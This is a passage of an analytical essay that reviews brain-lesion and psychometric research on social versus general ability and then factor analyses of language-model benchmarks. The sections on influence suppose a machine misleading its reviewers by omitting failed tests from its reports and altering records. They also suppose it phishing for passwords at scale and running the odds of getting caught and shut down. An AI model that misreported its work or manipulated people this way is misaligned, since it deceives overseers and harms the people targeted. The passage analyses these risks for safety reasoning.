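That experiment also suggests that EVR was unusual, because he had no trouble thinking of options. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) suggests the same. It compared 20 patients with ventromedial damage, 9 with damage higher up and further out in the frontal lobes, and 23 healthy people. Only the ventromedial patients were worse than the healthy people at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion. EVR's high intelligence may have helped him with Saver and Damasio's questions, much as high intelligence seems to help some autistic people compensate.

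Similar injuries can also have very different results. Phineas Gage, an American who survived an iron rod through the head in 1848, is famous for having lost his concern for other people. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes a man with a very similar injury whose social life and intellect stayed largely intact. A single patient is therefore weak evidence of what usually happens, so researchers need to study groups of patients.

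### Allowing for lost fluid intelligence

In group studies, patients with frontal damage may do badly on a social test merely because they have become worse at solving problems of any kind. Frontal damage often lowers fluid intelligence, which correlates with performance on nearly every test.

In *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (2010), Roca, Parr and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. They tested 44 patients with frontal damage, mostly from tumours or strokes, and 33 healthy people of similar age and estimated earlier IQ. On the Culture Fair test, which measures fluid intelligence with geometric puzzles, the patients averaged 91 and the healthy people 104.

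Both groups also took a card-sorting test, in which they had to work out by trial and error whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and then find the new rule each time it changed. The patients made 12.9 errors on average and the healthy people 8.0. Psychologists have long treated the test as a measure of specific frontal skills, such as switching rules.

To find out whether the extra errors came from lost fluid intelligence, Roca and colleagues used a method called analysis of covariance. Imagine a graph with fluid intelligence along the bottom and errors up the side, and a dot for each person. The method fits two parallel sloping lines, one through the patients and one through the healthy people. The vertical gap between the lines is the expected difference between a patient and a healthy person who have the same fluid intelligence:

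adjusted difference = difference in errors − slope × difference in fluid intelligence

If the patients' only problem is lower fluid intelligence, their dots lie further along the same line as the controls' dots, and the adjusted difference is zero. If they have also lost something else the test requires, they score worse than controls at every level of fluid intelligence.

Lost fluid intelligence explained almost all of the card-sorting deficit. The published averages and correlations imply that each one-point drop in fluid intelligence went with about 0.32 more errors. The patients scored 13 points lower, which accounts for 13 × 0.32 = 4.2 of their 4.9 extra errors. The remaining 0.7 could easily be chance.

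The result was different on the Faux Pas Test, which Roca and colleagues gave to 20 of the patients and 25 other healthy people. On average, the patients judged 17.5 of the 20 stories correctly and the healthy people 19.1. If the patients in this smaller group were also about 13 points lower in fluid intelligence, that would explain only about 0.5 of the 1.6-story difference. The patients still had a clear deficit after Roca and colleagues adjusted for measured fluid intelligence.

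On an early version of the Eyes Test, which had 17 photographs and a choice of two words for each, the patients averaged 13.9 and the healthy people 14.2, a difference that chance could explain. So these patients had trouble recognizing social blunders but little or none reading expressions in eyes, which is another reason to doubt that social ability is a single ability.

The method also bears on the dispute about what *g* is. Suppose Thomson was right and a fluid intelligence score is the sum of many separate processes. A patient who has lost one process but still matches a healthy person on the total must be better than that person at some of the others, so patients should beat their matches on some tests. Roca and colleagues found no test on which the patients as a group clearly did better. They also found no reliable differences between patients with damage in different parts of the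 frontal lobes, though some of these subgroups had only two or three members in the second experiment. This is modest evidence that fluid intelligence depends on something more unified than a sum of independent skills.

### What the deficit might be

Patients still showed a deficit on four tests with no obvious social content after adjustment for fluid intelligence, as they did on the Faux Pas Test. One of the four required patients to explain proverbs, another to finish sentences with an unrelated word, and a third to refrain from tapping the table.

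The fourth, the Hotel Task, gives people 15 minutes to try five office jobs, such as compiling bills and proofreading. They can't finish them all in that time, so they have to watch the clock and decide when to move on. The ideal is to spend three minutes on each job. The patients strayed from this by 585 seconds in total, compared with 319 for the healthy people.

People who scored lower than their fluid intelligence predicted on one of the five tests tended to do so on the others. The differences between actual and predicted scores were positively correlated for all ten pairs of tests when patients and healthy people were analysed together, but for only seven pairs among the patients alone. The patients who fell furthest below their predicted scores tended to have more damage at the front of the right frontal lobe.

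The patients may therefore have lost an ability to handle loosely defined situations, whether or not other people are involved. Matrix puzzles have clear instructions and one right answer, but social blunders aren't labelled, and nobody tells the person in the Hotel Task when to stop sorting coins. If this explanation is right, the Faux Pas deficit is weak evidence that engineering and social ability can separate, because an engineer running a project also has to handle loosely defined situations. A patient might still be able to solve a set problem in mechanics but not to manage the building of a bridge.

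### Dementia and multiple sclerosis

In *Intelligence and executive functions in frontotemporal dementia*, Roca, Manes and colleagues (2013) applied the same method to 14 healthy people and 35 people with a form of dementia that damages the frontal lobes and changes personality. They estimated *g* from six tests of memory, copying and reasoning, including a version of Raven's Matrices.

Performance on the social tests declined early. The 16 patients whose general mental performance was still above the usual cut-off for dementia already had substantial deficits on the Faux Pas Test and the Eyes Test, but their deficits in card sorting were mild enough to be due to chance. The 19 patients with worse general performance did badly on all the tests. When Roca and colleagues adjusted for *g*, the differences between the groups disappeared for card sorting but not for the Faux Pas Test. For the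 Eyes Test, the remaining difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

They also calculated each test's correlation with *g* within groups. This matters because an illness that lowers every score can make unrelated abilities correlate, as hookworm could among the army recruits. The within-group correlations were 0.01 for the Faux Pas Test and 0.29 for the Eyes Test.

*The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis* (Goitia, Bruno and colleagues, 2020) repeated the work with 36 patients and 42 healthy people. Multiple sclerosis damages the connections between neurons in many parts of the brain. The patients scored lower on a matrix test and averaged 17.5 on the Faux Pas Test, compared with 19.4 for the healthy people. The Faux Pas deficit remained after adjustment for matrix scores, fatigue or depression. The table compares the three studies.

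| | Frontal damage | Frontotemporal dementia | Multiple sclerosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting: correlation with *g* or fluid intelligence | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Card sorting: deficit after adjustment | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| Faux Pas Test: correlation with *g* or fluid intelligence | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Faux Pas Test: deficit after adjustment | remained | remained | remained |

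The correlations in the first column are for patients and healthy people together, so they are probably higher than the correlations within each group would be.

Getting the same result in three different conditions is impressive, but overlapping teams did all three studies. Doctors also diagnose the dementia partly by impaired social behaviour, so those patients, like the gifted autistic people, were selected partly for their social difficulties. This objection doesn't apply to the people with multiple sclerosis, who had only mild disability and were recruited at a clinic's routine appointments.

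The correlation of 0.01 comes from only 49 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.3. That range includes the raw correlations of about 0.2 between emotion recognition and intelligence in ordinary people. The sample is also too small to show that the Faux Pas Test depends less on *g* than the Eyes Test does.

Like many social tests, the Faux Pas Test also has a low ceiling. Healthy people in the multiple sclerosis study averaged 19.4 out of 20. Scores this close to the maximum push the correlation with fluid intelligence towards zero, so a linear adjustment for fluid intelligence removes too little of its effect. If spotting a blunder takes a certain amount of fluid intelligence and more doesn't help, patients below that amount could fail only because their fluid intelligence is too low, and still seem to have a specific social deficit.

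Roca, Manes and colleagues (2014), in *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*, found the familiar pattern in 15 patients without giving them a social test. Adjusting for general ability removed the patients' deficits in card sorting but not in the Hotel Task or the gambling task. Patients with multiple sclerosis, however, did much worse than healthy people on the Faux Pas Test but did not differ reliably from them on the Hotel Task. The two tests therefore can't measure exactly the same ability, and the Faux Pas deficit may be partly social.

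### Where the damage overlaps

If understanding people is general ability applied to people, brain damage that lowers one should often lower the other. In 2014 Aron Barbey and his colleagues looked for this pattern by giving 152 American veterans with brain injuries from the Vietnam War tests of general intelligence and a test of emotional intelligence as an ability.

The University of Illinois' *Researchers map emotional intelligence in the brain* describes how the researchers combined the veterans' scans into one three-dimensional map and divided it into small blocks. For each block, they compared the scores of veterans with damage there and veterans without. If those with damage tended to score lower, the ability probably depends on the area around that block. Veterans with higher general intelligence also had higher emotional intelligence, and many of the same areas in the frontal and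 parietal lobes mattered for both.

The overlap was not complete. *Lesion Mapping the Four-Factor Structure of Emotional Intelligence* (Operskalski, Paul and colleagues, 2015), a study of 130 of the same veterans, summarises a further analysis from the earlier work. After the researchers removed what emotional intelligence shared with general intelligence and personality, low scores still went with damage to the right orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eye, and the left parietal cortex. This fits a hierarchy in which emotional intelligence depends heavily on *g* but also on something separate from it.

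Language may explain some of the overlap. Martín-Aguiar, Fernández-Berrocal and Megías-Robles (2026), in *Searching for the neural correlates of emotional intelligence*, list the brain's main language network among the areas where damage was associated with low emotional intelligence in Barbey's study. A veteran with impaired language will do worse on a verbal intelligence test and on questions about the causes of sadness, even if he still understands sad people. The evidence is also narrow, because Martín-Aguiar and colleagues found only four studies of brain damage and emotional intelligence that met their standards, and three used all-male samples of veterans from the same register.

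An overlap on a map can also be misleading because a metal fragment or a stroke usually damages neighbouring areas together. If one area served general intelligence and its neighbour emotional intelligence, patients with damage to both areas would score low on both kinds of test, and each ability could appear to depend on the whole damaged region.

Researchers also disagree about which areas general intelligence depends on. In 2010 Jan Gläscher and his colleagues used the Wechsler scales to map *g* in a large group of patients. They linked low scores to damage in frontal and parietal areas and the connections between them, especially on the left. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues objected in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (2022) that many Wechsler questions test knowledge. They gave 12 problems from Raven's advanced test to 227 patients with damage on one side of the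 brain and 165 healthy people.

The 146 patients with frontal damage did worse than the healthy people, and damage on the right lowered performance more than damage on the left. The 81 patients with damage elsewhere, including the parietal lobes, did as well as the healthy people. Cipolotti and colleagues also tested the idea that fluid intelligence depends on a "multiple-demand" network, a set of areas active during many kinds of difficult task. Patients whose damage reached this network did no worse than the others. The researchers used a statistical method designed to separate the effects of losing an area from effects that reflect only how injuries happen to spread.

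If Gläscher's map is right, many of the left-sided brain regions that support emotional intelligence also support *g*. Cipolotti and colleagues think fluid intelligence depends mainly on the right frontal lobe. If so, it shares less with emotional intelligence, and their overlap in the veterans may be largely verbal. Engineering presumably draws on knowledge as well as fluid intelligence, so we can't tell from either map how separate engineers' technical skill is from their social skill.

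### Patients who still understand minds

Some patients show the opposite pattern, losing much of their general mental ability but still understanding other minds. In 2000 Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man, S.A., who had lost almost all his grammar after damage to the left side of his brain. He could use single words but could not build or reliably understand sentences. He could still work out what someone with a false belief would think, once the researchers put the questions in very simple form. He could also still reason about physical causes, so his case shows that both social and physical reasoning can survive the loss of almost all grammar, but not that either can survive the loss of the other.

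In 2004 Chris Bird and his colleagues described G.T., a woman whose stroke had destroyed much of the inner surface of both frontal lobes. Brain scans of healthy people had led many researchers to believe this area was essential for theory of mind. G.T. had serious trouble with planning and other kinds of mental control, but she performed normally on a range of theory of mind tests, so the area may not be necessary for theory of mind.

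G.T. and EVR do not form a double dissociation, because EVR also passed his social tests, so the tests showed no loss of the ability to understand people in either patient. B.M., whom Cordelia Fine and her colleagues described in 2001, is a better contrast with G.T. He had damage, probably from birth or early childhood, to the left amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that is important for emotion. He was very poor at understanding what other people think, yet he performed much like healthy people on many tests of mental control.

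Together the two cases suggest that theory of mind doesn't simply depend on good mental control, or mental control on theory of mind. They are only two people, though, and B.M. had diagnoses of Asperger syndrome and schizophrenia, so his brain may have differed in other ways. Plaut's simulation shows that even a perfect double dissociation would not prove that the brain has a separate module for each ability. Mental control is also only a small part of technical ability, and the researchers did not test their patients on tasks such as finding a fault in a pump.

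### Damage before learning

All the patients injured as adults had learned about people before they were hurt. S.A. grew up with language and probably used it to learn what beliefs are. He could later apply that knowledge without grammar. Autistic children, by contrast, seem to need a good deal of language before they pass false-belief tasks. A person can therefore need an ability to learn a skill but not to use it later.

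The main weakness of adult cases as evidence about machines is that they show that the brain maintains social and technical skills separately, but not that it learned them separately. Even if one general learning process built both skills, an injury in middle age could destroy the social one and leave the other. A machine that is good at engineering and has not yet learned about people differs from a patient who has lost what he knew about them.

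If general ability were enough for learning how to live, one might expect EVR to have relearned it, since he had plenty of intelligence and many painful lessons. Schneider and Koenigs report that poor performance on the gambling task is stable over time in patients like him. But adults also struggle to recover a lost language, so a failure to relearn in adulthood doesn't show that a child would have failed to learn.

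Damage in infancy is a better test. In 1999 researchers at the University of Iowa described two young adults, a woman and a man, with damage to the front of the brain. A car had run over the woman when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the man when he was three months old. Both grew up in stable homes with educated parents and had well-adjusted siblings. Their scores on standard tests of intelligence and school subjects were mostly in the normal range.

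Both patients lied often, stole, had no lasting friends and could not keep a job. Unlike EVR, they also did badly on questions about social situations. They thought of few ways to settle a conflict and reasoned about moral dilemmas mainly in terms of avoiding punishment, as children of about ten do. The researchers suggested that the two had never acquired the social knowledge that people injured as adults keep. If so, they failed to learn it despite normal general ability and a good upbringing.

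Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues (2009), in *Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex*, checked how regular this pattern is. They studied all seven patients in the Iowa register who had damage to the front of the brain before about age five, including two who appear to be the same people described earlier. Five had marked social problems with generally normal intelligence, one had social problems and low intelligence, and one had neither. Seven other people with childhood damage elsewhere in the brain did not show the pattern. The psychologist who rated the patients' behaviour knew the purpose of the study, which could have influenced the ratings, but a biased rater would not easily explain the adults' inability to live independently.

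It is less clear what these patients failed to learn. Anderson and colleagues retell the case of J.P., born in 1912, who as a toddler repeatedly wandered more than a mile from home. Neither scolding nor whipping had any effect. He was elaborately polite to adults, but other children strongly disliked him. The two patients from 1999 were also insensitive to punishment, and they kept choosing the bad decks in the gambling task.

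Children learn much of what they know about people from the consequences of their own behaviour. Someone who isn't bothered by an angry friend has less reason to work out why the friend is angry. These patients may have had the ability to learn about people but lacked the emotional reactions that make other children use it. That would be a problem of motivation, which need not stop a machine that learns about people by predicting what they say or do. The two patients also did badly on a planning puzzle that involves moving discs between pegs, so their difficulties were not purely social.

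Early frontal damage does not always have this result. *Early bilateral and massive compromise of the frontal lobes* describes GC, an eight-year-old with damage to nearly all of both frontal lobes. GC had poor mental control and trouble with abstract thinking, but kept much of the ability to deal with emotions and other people, which is roughly the reverse of the Iowa pattern. GC may still develop social problems later, since the man from the 1999 study had only mild difficulties in his first years at school.

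The early cases are the best human evidence that general ability doesn't automatically produce social knowledge, even with years of exposure to other people. The Iowa patients' general ability, however, was mostly average. An exceptionally able child with the same injury might have reasoned out much of what other children pick up from experience, but these studies included no such child.

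## Whether reading people well means influencing them well

The two young adults in Iowa with early frontal damage lied often, but they knew little about other people and their lies did them little good. They wanted to deceive but apparently weren't very skilled at it. Nearly all the tests described so far measure how well someone reads people, while the worry about machines is mostly that they will manipulate people. Research on bargaining, leadership and lying gives some idea of how closely the two abilities are related in humans.

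### Bargaining and leadership

In their meta-analysis *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013) found that cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and many personality traits predicted how negotiations turned out. Researchers had long thought that it mattered little who was negotiating, a consensus that Sharma and colleagues trace to an early review of limited data.

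A good outcome in a negotiation can also be one that benefits both sides. In *Sense and sensibility*, pairs of people negotiated as an employee and a recruiter. General mental ability had no relation to the results, though a single study can easily miss a modest effect. Those who were better at recognising emotions reached deals worth more to the pair as a whole and to the other negotiator. If the employee cares most about salary and the recruiter about the starting date, for example, someone who notices this can propose a trade that suits both. Good readers of emotion may use their skill to find such trades instead of exploiting the other person.

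Some bargaining tactics hardly require reading anyone. A meta-analysis in Sharma's dissertation found that negotiators who show negative emotions such as anger win more concessions, but that the other side then trusts them less and is less willing to work with them again. Sharma, Elfenbein and colleagues analysed 64 studies of such displays in *The Effects of Emotional Expressions in Negotiation*. A negotiator could do quite well by pretending to be angry with everyone, as long as they didn't have to deal with the same people again.

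Intelligence is also modestly related to leadership. In 2004 the psychologist Timothy Judge and his colleagues combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.27 after statistical corrections. Leadership was more closely related to how intelligent a leader seemed to others than to scores on written tests. Leaders also influence people through expertise and the power to promote or dismiss them, so we can infer little from this correlation about skill at persuasion, and even less about manipulation.

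### Good liars and good lie detectors

If deceiving people and reading them depend on the same ability, good liars should be good at spotting lies. Bella DePaulo and Robert Rosenthal found no such link in 1979, and neither did a later study, but in both studies the liars and their judges never talked to each other. Wright, Berry and Bird tested the idea face to face in *You can't kid a kidder* (2012).

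In one experiment, 51 adults took part in groups of five or six strangers. Everyone first wrote down whether they agreed with ten statements, such as one about banning smoking in public places. In each round, one person got a card with an instruction to give either their true opinion or a false one on one of these topics, and argued for it for about 20 seconds. The others then judged whether that person was lying. The most credible speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50.

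Someone who calls every statement a lie will catch every lie, so Wright and colleagues used a measure that allows for suspicion:

d′ = z(share of lies called lies) − z(share of truths called lies)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. On average, the judges judged 57.1% of the lies and 48.9% of the truths to be lies, which gives a d′ of 0.18 − (−0.03) = 0.21. Guessing would give 0, and a judge who was right about 84% of the lies and 84% of the truths would score about 2. The same formula, applied to one speaker's statements, measures how easily others could detect that speaker's lies.

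The table shows the correlation between the two scores in this experiment and in later ones that used the same game. A negative correlation means that people who were better at detecting lies tended to tell lies that were harder to detect. The later experiments come from *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive* (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015) and *Dark Personality and Interpersonal Deception in Prison* (Turi, 2025).

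| Experiment | Participants | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues, 2012 | 51 adults | −0.35 |
| Wright and colleagues, 2015 | 75 adults | −0.47 |
| Turi, general public | 60 adults | −0.28 |
| Turi, prisoners | 80 adults | 0.04 |

Outside prison, the two skills go together to some extent. Prisoners may be a real exception, but the plausible range for their correlation (−0.18 to 0.27) overlaps with the range for the general public (−0.52 to −0.02). *Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals* (Dolan, 2025) reports that prisoners who had trouble describing their own feelings were worse at both spotting and telling lies.

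Neither skill was clearly related to IQ in the first experiment. But only 31 people took the IQ test, so the experiment could easily have missed a correlation of 0.3. Wright and colleagues also found no relation to empathy, but they measured it by questionnaire, and self-ratings are a poor guide to how well people read others.

Practice may explain part of the link. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple … The "deception-general" ability*, suggest that people learn from experience how deception works and use this knowledge both to lie and to spot lies. In the 2015 experiment, people who found lying more acceptable told lies that were somewhat harder to detect (correlation 0.25). They did not report clearly less guilt or anxiety when they lied, so they may have lied more often in the past.

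Even an unskilled liar has a good chance of being believed, because most people are bad at spotting lies. Wright and colleagues' 2013 review describes a meta-analysis in which 54% of nearly 24,500 judgements were correct. People typically recognise about 65% of truths but miss about 60% of lies. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that whether a lie succeeds depends more on who is lying than on who is judging.

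A machine might have some advantages in lying that don't depend on understanding people. In the 2012 experiment, speakers waited an average of 6.5 seconds before a lie and 4.6 seconds before a truth, and the better liars tended to show a smaller difference. A machine can answer after the same delay every time. But the lies in the experiment were about private opinions, which the judges could not check, whereas a reviewer can test a false claim about the strength of a bridge.

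### People who want to manipulate

Psychologists call the personality traits of Machiavellianism (a cynical willingness to use people), narcissism and psychopathy the "dark triad". People high in these traits are more willing than most to exploit others. If understanding people naturally led to manipulating them, such people should be unusually perceptive or clever.

People who score high on the Dark Triad traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) are not unusually clever. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples totalling 10,313 people. It tested the "evil genius" hypothesis, that clever people tend to be more exploitative, against the opposite idea that people manipulate others to make up for low intelligence. The average correlations between general mental ability and the three traits ranged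 from −0.05 to 0.03, which supports neither idea. A later meta-analysis of 143 studies, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, found correlations from −0.06 to 0.08, according to the website Clearer Thinking.

People with more psychopathic traits don't seem unusually perceptive either. Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, combined 42 studies of 7,463 people and found a correlation of −0.13 between psychopathic traits and theory of mind. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, about 46 of every 100 people with above-average psychopathic traits are also above average at theory of mind, compared with 50 expected by chance. The correlation was about the same whether people were working out others' thoughts or their feelings. This contradicts the common view, which Greenberg and colleagues hold, that people with psychopathy understand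 others well but don't share their feelings.

Song and colleagues suggest that people high in psychopathic traits may rely on assumptions about others, or on shallow flattery and deceit, without really understanding the people they try to manipulate. That is plausible, but their meta-analysis didn't measure whether anyone's manipulation worked.

In the lying game, which did measure success, Wright and colleagues (2015) found that none of the three traits made people better at lying or at spotting lies. Among Turi's prisoners, a general measure of dark personality had almost no relation to skill at lying (0.04), and those who scored higher on it were slightly worse at detecting lies (−0.20). *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples totalling 43,907 people and found that those higher in Machiavellianism or psychopathy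 tended to do their jobs less well.

How often people lie is a poor guide to how well they lie. In *Who Lies?*, Kashy and DePaulo (1996) asked 77 students and 70 other adults to keep a diary of their lies for a week. Those who told more lies were more manipulative and more concerned with the impression they made, but also more sociable. Sociable people may lie more simply because they have more conversations.

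Whether someone deceives or exploits other people depends on opportunity as well as skill and motive. A carer who handles an old man's post and bank account can deceive him without being especially perceptive. Even a brilliant con artist can deceive hardly anyone from solitary confinement. A good therapist may know how to exploit a patient but never do it.

### What requires a model of the person

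Some kinds of influence do depend on understanding a particular individual. The clearest is tailoring an argument to one listener. An engineer who wants approval for a risky design might stress the savings to a finance director and the elegance of the solution to a fellow engineer. Timing is another, because the same request may succeed after good news and fail at the end of a bad day. The hardest is probably anticipating suspicion. To sustain a deception, a liar has to track what the other person has heard, what they might check and what would strike them as odd. This is the same kind of reasoning as in the false-belief task, but the liar has to keep doing it as the conversation changes.

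Other methods of influence need much less skill at reading people. Stock techniques such as flattery, false urgency and displays of anger work on many people, and a manipulator can copy them from someone else. These techniques still reflect knowledge about people in general, but the manipulator doesn't need to understand why they work.

A machine can even discover a technique by trial and error, as a website does when it keeps whichever headlines get the most clicks. Suppose one message persuades 1 person in 200 and another persuades 1 in 100. If a machine sends each to 5,000 people, the first should persuade about 25 and the second about 50, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The machine can then drop the first message without an explanation of why the second works better.

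Controlling information may take less social skill than any other way of influencing people. If a machine writes the test reports that its reviewers read, it can mislead them by leaving out the failed tests. It needs to know that failures lead to rejection, but not which reviewer is vain or tired. Technical ability can help, for example by letting the machine alter the records that reviewers would use to check its work.

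### One person in 200

Suppose a crude message asking for a password works on only 1 person in 200, and a machine sends it to 1,000 people. The chance that any one of them refuses is 199/200, or 0.995. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one person complies is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.993

The machine therefore has a 99.3% chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts, and would average about five, even though it has no model of anyone and its message fails 99.5% of the time. A human swindler who had to make each approach in person might give up long before the thousandth, but software can make them all in minutes.

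But if the machine has to influence one particular person in a single attempt, its chance is 0.5%. If it has to influence all three members of a review board, and each decides independently, its chance is one in 8 million. Skill at reading people matters much more when there are few targets and no second tries.

It also matters when failures have consequences. Suppose that 1% of the people who refuse report the message, and that the first report shuts the machine down. On each attempt, the chance of success is 0.005 and the chance of a report is 0.995 × 0.01 = 0.00995. The chance that a success comes first is

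0.005 / (0.005 + 0.00995) = 0.33

So even this low rate of reporting cuts the machine's chance from 99.3% to about one in three. A machine that read people better, and so could pick out susceptible targets and succeed with 1 in 20, would still have an 84% chance because it would need far fewer attempts. Poor social ability is a handicap here only because people report the failures and others act on the reports.

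Real attempts are not fully independent. One person's warning may protect a whole office, making the machine's task harder. But if many people share a weakness, such as trusting messages that seem to come from their manager, one success may lead to others.

### Whether a poor reader of people would be harmless

An engineering machine that was bad with people would probably be bad at the manipulation people fear most, which is a long deception tailored to someone who is watching for it. Its lack of social ability would give some real protection if it dealt only with a few alert reviewers who checked its claims independently and stopped it at the first sign of dishonesty.

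A machine's poor social ability would protect people less if the machine could contact large numbers of them, keep trying after failures or decide what its reviewers saw. None of these requires it to be good at reading people, and its makers might allow all three for ordinary reasons, such as letting it order parts, answer customers and write its own reports. Such a machine could still do harm by manipulation, and how much would depend at least as much on what it was trying to achieve and whom it could reach as on its social ability.

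## Whether language models strong at technical work are also strong with people

Researchers can look for a link between technical and social ability in AI models, as they do in people. They run each model on a set of benchmarks, which are standard collections of questions and tasks, and correlate the scores across models as Spearman did across schoolboys. Most of this work uses large language models, which learn to predict the next word in large amounts of text. Developers then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks, a stage called post-training.

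### A general factor among models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) correlated the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of mathematics, reading, knowledge and common sense. All 66 correlations were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the differences between models. A set of mathematics questions depended on this factor most, with a loading of 0.96.

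The factor is so strong partly because models don't get tired. They can answer hundreds or thousands of questions per test, so chance has little effect on their scores. The tests were also rather alike. None required spatial ability or measured social ability. The closest to a social test was one of common sense, in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a scene. In one item, a woman is trying to bath a dog that keeps running away, and the right answer is that she gets it wet and it runs away again. Choosing that answer takes some knowledge of dogs but hardly any insight into the woman's mind.

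Scores on the common-sense test correlated at 0.79 to 0.95 with the reading and knowledge tests, but at 0.37 to 0.61 with the mathematics tests. Mathematical skill may therefore be somewhat separate from a grasp of everyday life, although some of the mathematics tests were short, which made them less reliable.

Later analyses also found a strong general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the differences among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), one factor accounted for 81.5% of the differences among 83 models on six kinds of creative task. This factor remained after the researchers controlled for scores on a set of reasoning puzzles, so creative ability isn't just skill at puzzles. But controlling for those scores doesn't rule out other common causes, such as model size.

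### How the factor changes over time

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the possible scores were missing. Nineteen of the models had complete scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. For these models, the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models, captured 90% of that variation.

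Much of that is due to progress over time, because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Children's height and vocabulary similarly correlate in a sample that includes both toddlers and teenagers, because both increase with age. When Krakauer removed the straight-line trend over time, the share fell to 77%, so models that were unusually good for their date at one kind of task still tended to be good at the others.

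He also divided the models into four periods and repeated the calculation with four benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Share captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the factor was strongest when developers were all making models bigger in much the same way, and weakened when some began to specialise. In the last period, developers introduced reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before answering and are especially good at hard mathematics and science.

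That is a reasonable story, but the table is weak evidence for it. If four models had random scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still capture about 60% of the variance on average, only slightly less than the 64% observed. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. When he instead added the models to a sample one by one, the first component's share stayed above 90%.

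He also examined the correlations that remained after removing the general component. Hard mathematics and science correlated positively, as did programming and school arithmetic, while most correlations between the two groups were negative. The remaining correlations averaged −0.24. The method alone produces almost exactly that average, because when five benchmarks count about equally towards a component, each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero. The grouping may still be real, but both groups are technical, so it is not evidence about whether social ability is separate.

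### The deep and the contingent reading

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* is a similar analysis by a research group that tracks AI progress. The main component explained about half the variance in scores, and every benchmark contributed positively to it. A weaker component separated agentic work, in which a model carries out many steps on a computer by itself, from mathematics and interpreting images. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on this weaker component, which explains the title's "Claudiness", and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored lowest. The component was only slightly larger than one would expect from random data.

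Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce such scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many abilities, and developers have to improve each one separately. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on all the abilities.

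The history of AI has examples that look like each world. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, could do nothing else. But early language models outdid specialised programs at many language tasks after learning only to predict text from the web. Epoch AI takes the weaker component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic programming and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

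If the link between technical and social skill is deep, the makers of an engineering machine could hardly raise its engineering to the highest level without also making it better with people. If the link is contingent, they could avoid this by leaving out the social training. Today's models would show the same correlations either way, so we can't use those correlations to tell which is true, for much the same reason that we can't use test scores alone to decide between the four accounts of g in humans.

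Model size is another possible common cause. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in such studies is often a proxy for model size. If two skills are related only through size, and each correlates with size at 0.85, they will correlate with each other at 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72, almost the same as Ilić and Gignac's average.

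Size, measured by a model's number of parameters (adjustable values), can't be the whole explanation. In Ilić and Gignac's data, parameter count correlated with the general factor at 0.54, so it accounted for about 29% of the differences between models on that factor. But models of the same size can differ in the amount and quality of the text they learned from, and a developer with more money can usually improve both.

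### Modelling minds and quantitative reasoning

All these factor analyses cover very little skill with people, because their benchmarks mostly test mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) compares technical and social skill more directly.

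They had GPT-4o, a language model, rate how much each of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks requires each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, from 0 to 5 or more. One scale is for modelling minds, which *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes as reasoning about how people's beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions might combine to determine what they do. The question about Sally's ball might be at level 4 on this scale and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it has an even chance of answering a question correctly.

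This method has an advantage over factor analysis because a model's ability on one of Zhou and colleagues' scales depends only on its own answers. The factors that researchers find depend on which models and benchmarks they include, and Zhou and colleagues mention an earlier study that found three factors where Ilić and Gignac found one.

The researchers tested 15 models and found that the reasoning models were clearly better than the others at quantitative and logical reasoning. They were surprised that these models were also clearly better at modelling minds. Even a small model with 7 billion parameters, trained on the output of a larger reasoning model, showed both improvements. On hard questions about minds, models that did not reason step by step generally plateaued at around level 4, while the reasoning models still answered some questions correctly at higher levels.

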